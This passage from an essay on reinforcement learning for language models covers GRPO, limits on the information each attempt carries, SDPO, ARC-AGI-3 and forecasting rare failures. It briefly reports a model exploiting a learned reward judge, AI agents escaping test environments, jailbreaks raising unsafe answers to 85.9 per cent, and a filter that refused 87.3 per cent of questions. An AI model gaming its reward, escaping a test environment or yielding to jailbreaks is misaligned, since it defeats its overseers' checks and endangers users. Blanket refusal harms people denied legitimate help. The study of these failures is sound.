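where r is the reward for the attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

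This is a form of the policy gradient, with the group's average subtracted to reduce noise. For each attempt, training tries to increase

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

Here ρ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good attempt's probability beyond that range brings no further benefit. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, which the team replaced every 400 updates.

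*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, which many laboratories had used before, also trains a value function, which for a language model is a second network about as large as the policy. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper by Guo and colleagues, the value is also hard to predict halfway through an answer because the model may later find a mistake and start again. In a test on maths problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO therefore mainly saves computing and tuning. It does not solve credit assignment, because every token in a correct attempt gets the same A, including those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected.

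Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model also started to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches without having been shown how.

### What pretraining contributes

Without pretraining, this procedure would hardly ever produce a reward. A model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts.

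The pretrained model already succeeded on 15.6 per cent of attempts at AIME problems. If it had that chance on every problem, 93 per cent of groups would contain at least one correct attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the pretraining text contained a lot of maths and code, so the model could write plausible solutions and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have been trained on more examples of machine reasoning than its training method suggests.

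Pretraining thus does for a language model what demonstrations and earlier robot data do for a robot arm. Counting only the reinforcement learning samples leaves out a very large amount of experience. DeepSeek's model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before its first maths attempt.

Pretraining helps less on problems the model almost never solves. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that if a fraction p of attempts succeed, a reliable estimate of even one component of the gradient can take on the order of 1/p attempts. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, one such estimate can take about 10,000 attempts.

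### How much a pass or fail can teach

Information theory gives an upper limit on what the model can learn from each result. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. The result carries less information when it is easier to predict. The table also gives the share of 16-attempt groups that contain both successes and failures, since GRPO learns only from those.

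| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.6% |

A model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time also gets only 0.08 bits of information per attempt. Turning a good model into a very reliable one is therefore slow, even though many uses require that reliability.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares these figures with pretraining. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The next token becomes easier to predict as the model learns, so Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. Ten thousand tokens of text therefore provide around 30,000 bits, while a pass or fail after ten thousand tokens of reasoning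 provides at most one bit.

Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour and a half might use a million tokens, but would still provide at most one bit of information. Overall, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computing than pretraining.

Ord acknowledges that this is a limit on what a model could learn, and that the amount it actually learns may be quite different. A score for partial success could also carry more than one bit. The bits may differ in value too, because knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment is not.

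R1-Zero's 10,400 training updates used about 5.3 million attempts, so the checks on its answers provided at most 5.3 million bits, or roughly 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining had offered about eight million times as much. Yet the model's AIME success rate rose fivefold during this training. Pretraining had probably already given the model most of the skills it needed, and a little information was enough to make it use them more often.

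Ord suggests that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, while reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on the kinds of tasks that developers choose for training. If so, a high score on such a task is weaker evidence of general ability than it was for earlier models.

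### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord also tried to measure how much extra training helps, mostly using charts that OpenAI released for its reasoning models. On one chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent. On another, using 100 times as much computing to answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent.

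At those rates, it would take 10,000 times as much training to get from 20 to 80 per cent. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 shows a similar trend. Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 100 times as much pretraining is worth about 1,000 times as much computing at the time of use. Matching each tenfold increase in computing at the time of use takes 100 times as much reinforcement learning, so a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

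Companies could make such increases at first because they had been using very little computing for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total computing by only about 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that reasoning ability might make another jump or two before companies ran out of increases that add little to the total.

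The low information per episode does not by itself explain these poor returns. Suppose a model's score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in computing C, and that reinforcement learning needs k times as much computing as some other method to reach a given score. Then

score = a + b·log₁₀(C/k) = (a − b·log₁₀ k) + b·log₁₀ C

The factor k lowers the whole line but doesn't change its slope, b. Even if k is 10,000, the next tenfold increase adds as many points as it would with the other method.

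The slope becomes shallower if efficiency falls during training, which longer answers can cause. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total computing grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much computing allows only ten times as many episodes. This halves the slope. Guo and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer. But Ord's estimate implies a slope only a third as steep as that of pretraining, so longer answers would explain only part of the difference.

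Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord read the slopes off a few data points, and that better algorithms can change them. In one much smaller-scale study of reinforcement learning, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

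Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, which make each use of the model more expensive. But it expects those costs to fall quickly. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate large ones may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

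Progress has sped up since then, although Ord's argument might suggest a slowdown. His essay cited a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. This does not prove Ord wrong about reinforcement learning, because pretraining has also improved quickly. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates that text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

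### Learning more from each attempt

Several methods from 2026 are designed to get more than one bit of information from each attempt. For example, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1 after each step, and rewards the agent accordingly. On a set of simulated robot tasks, this was 1.8 times as sample-efficient as giving a reward only at the end, measured by the training steps needed to reach the same success rate. In the language-model experiment, the gain was only about 1.1-fold.

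A failed attempt often produces useful information that GRPO ignores. When a program crashes, for example, the computer usually reports the line and the type of error. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages to work out which tokens were at fault. Their method, SDPO, shows the model the error message and recalculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. The credit for a token is

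A_t = ln( probability with the feedback / probability without it )

If the model lowers a token's probability from 80 per cent to 20 per cent after seeing the error, that token gets ln(0.25), or −1.39. A token whose probability stays the same gets zero. In one example, the model wrote code to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that n should be left out. The model then lowered its probability for the part of the code that included n and left most of the rest unchanged.

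With SDPO, a model can learn where it went wrong even if it has never succeeded. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on programming questions so hard that the starting model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving each in 64 attempts. Repeated guessing needed three times as many attempts as SDPO to have the same chance of finding a solution.

On a broader set of 131 programming questions, SDPO reached 48.8 per cent and GRPO 41.2 per cent, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The model practised on the same questions it was scored on, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would do on new ones. Training used a random half of each question's tests, and scoring used all of them. In a separate experiment on science questions and tool use, where the test questions were new, SDPO's lead was smaller (70.2 against 66.6 per cent). The environment in that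 experiment gave no error messages, so SDPO used the model's own successful attempts as feedback on its failures.

The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback to correct its mistakes. SDPO helped large models much more than small ones, and did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states that there is no reason to expect an improvement unless the model does better with the feedback than without it.

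Written criticism can help with tasks that produce no error messages. Song and colleagues had one model attempt a task, a second model criticise the attempt, and the first model try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such exchanges made the second attempt better but hardly improved the first, so the model still needed a critic. They tried two solutions, one that trains the model to give its improved answer straight away and another that trains it to predict the criticism as well as to earn rewards.

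If criticism in the first method makes nearly every second attempt correct, comparing those attempts with each other gives an A close to zero, and the model learns almost nothing from them. Song and colleagues therefore compare them with the average reward of the first attempts. If 20 per cent of first attempts succeed, a correct second attempt scores 0.8 above that average.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, without any criticism, after training.

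| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from improved answers | Predicting the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains were large on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the practice problems, and much smaller in maths. When Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with a statement of whether the answer was right, the first method did worse, so the content of the criticism matters. But the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion. Some of the improvement may be knowledge passed on from a stronger model, and a company training the world's strongest model would have no stronger model to use as the critic.

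### Learning an unfamiliar game

The efficiency of training is separate from how quickly the trained model learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation launched a test of the latter, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

The test counts actions, much as Dorner's definition of sample efficiency does. It compares the number of actions that the model takes to complete a level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, and squares the ratio:

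level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. As in Atari 100K, extra computing between actions does not count.

At launch, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all of the games and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A model that completed every level with the same efficiency would score 70.3 per cent if it used about 19 per cent more actions than the baseline. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the software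 around a model can affect its result.

This is close to the fairer test that the Atari comparison lacked, because the model has broad experience before it plays an unfamiliar game. It can learn the game without changing its network, by reading the record of what it has tried and choosing its next action accordingly. A few hundred actions can then be enough, whereas BBF, which has to adjust its network, uses 100,000 steps per game.

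The result makes it hard to argue that deep learning systems must need far more trials than people to learn a new task. It does not show that training has become efficient, because Astra's score does not count the text and practice used to train the model. The score would also be less impressive if the model had trained on many similar games, because the test games would then be more familiar.

A robot controlled by a model that learns within a task might need only a few trials in a new kitchen, and so have fewer accidents. But its behaviour would depend on what had happened in that kitchen so far, so a test in one kitchen would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in another.

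### Longer tasks and realistic practice

Training a model on maths problems requires only known answers, but training it on office work requires a copy of the software, files and accounts the job involves, and a reliable way to judge the result. Even programming problems take preparation. *DeepSeek-R1* describes collecting more than 7,600 problems from two competition websites that do not publish their tests. The team had another model write candidate tests, used correct solutions to remove faulty tests, and kept those that caught mistakes in wrong solutions.

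Poor judging does more harm the longer training continues. DeepSeek used a learned judge to reward general helpfulness, which no program can check, and found that the model would eventually exploit it. The team therefore used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage. Checking results with a program is safer, but only if the check covers everything that matters, because a model that deletes a customer's data while fixing a bug may still pass all the tests.

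Time is the other constraint. Guo and colleagues had not used reinforcement learning on a large scale for software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. Suppose a company could run 10,000 attempts at once and wanted to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million. This would take less than two days if each attempt lasted five minutes, but almost six months if each lasted eight hours. If each attempt were a month-long project, each copy of the model would get about one result a month.

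Some of this delay is computing time, which faster hardware can shorten. Faster hardware can't shorten the wait for a customer to reply or a chemical reaction to finish, and robots face the same limit when they learn in the physical world. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that future models could check their answers with laboratory experiments, which would slow training and bring back physical risks.

Practice in simulation can also cause harm outside it. AI agents have got out of test environments and affected other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

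### Forecasting rare failures

Testing short answers is much cheaper than testing cars, but language models also have far more opportunities to fail. If a service answers a billion questions a day and gives a dangerous answer once in ten million, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in ten million would take 30 million tests without a failure, by the rule of three.

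Developers can calculate the probability that a language model will give a particular harmful answer, even if the model never gives it in testing, by multiplying together the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team led by researchers at Anthropic, build on this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce the harmful behaviour, then study how the highest probability rises as they add more questions.

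In their data, the negative logarithm of that highest probability shrinks roughly as a power of the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 10^8 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10^4 chance, so the exponent halves from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a one in ten chance. A company could then expect dangerous answers after launch even though it had seen none in 1,000 tests.

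Jones and colleagues used the method to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Like the accelerated driving tests, the method gets more information from each trial by concentrating on the dangerous cases. It also depends on a similar assumption, that the test questions resemble the ones the model will receive in use.

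People who want a harmful answer can break that assumption on purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of a set of risky questions. When testers combined the questions with *jailbreaks*, instructions designed to get round a model's training, the figure rose to 85.9 per cent. An external filter, which works somewhat like a shield, reduced it to 4.3 per cent, but the system then refused 87.3 per cent of the questions. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

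Long tasks are harder to test. An agent may take thousands of actions, and many different sequences of them can lead to a harmful result, so calculating the probability of one text is less useful. Developers can still count failures, but if each attempt takes eight hours, 10,000 copies of the agent running in parallel would need 100 days to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. At the rate METR reports, the length of task that models can complete would nearly double in that time.
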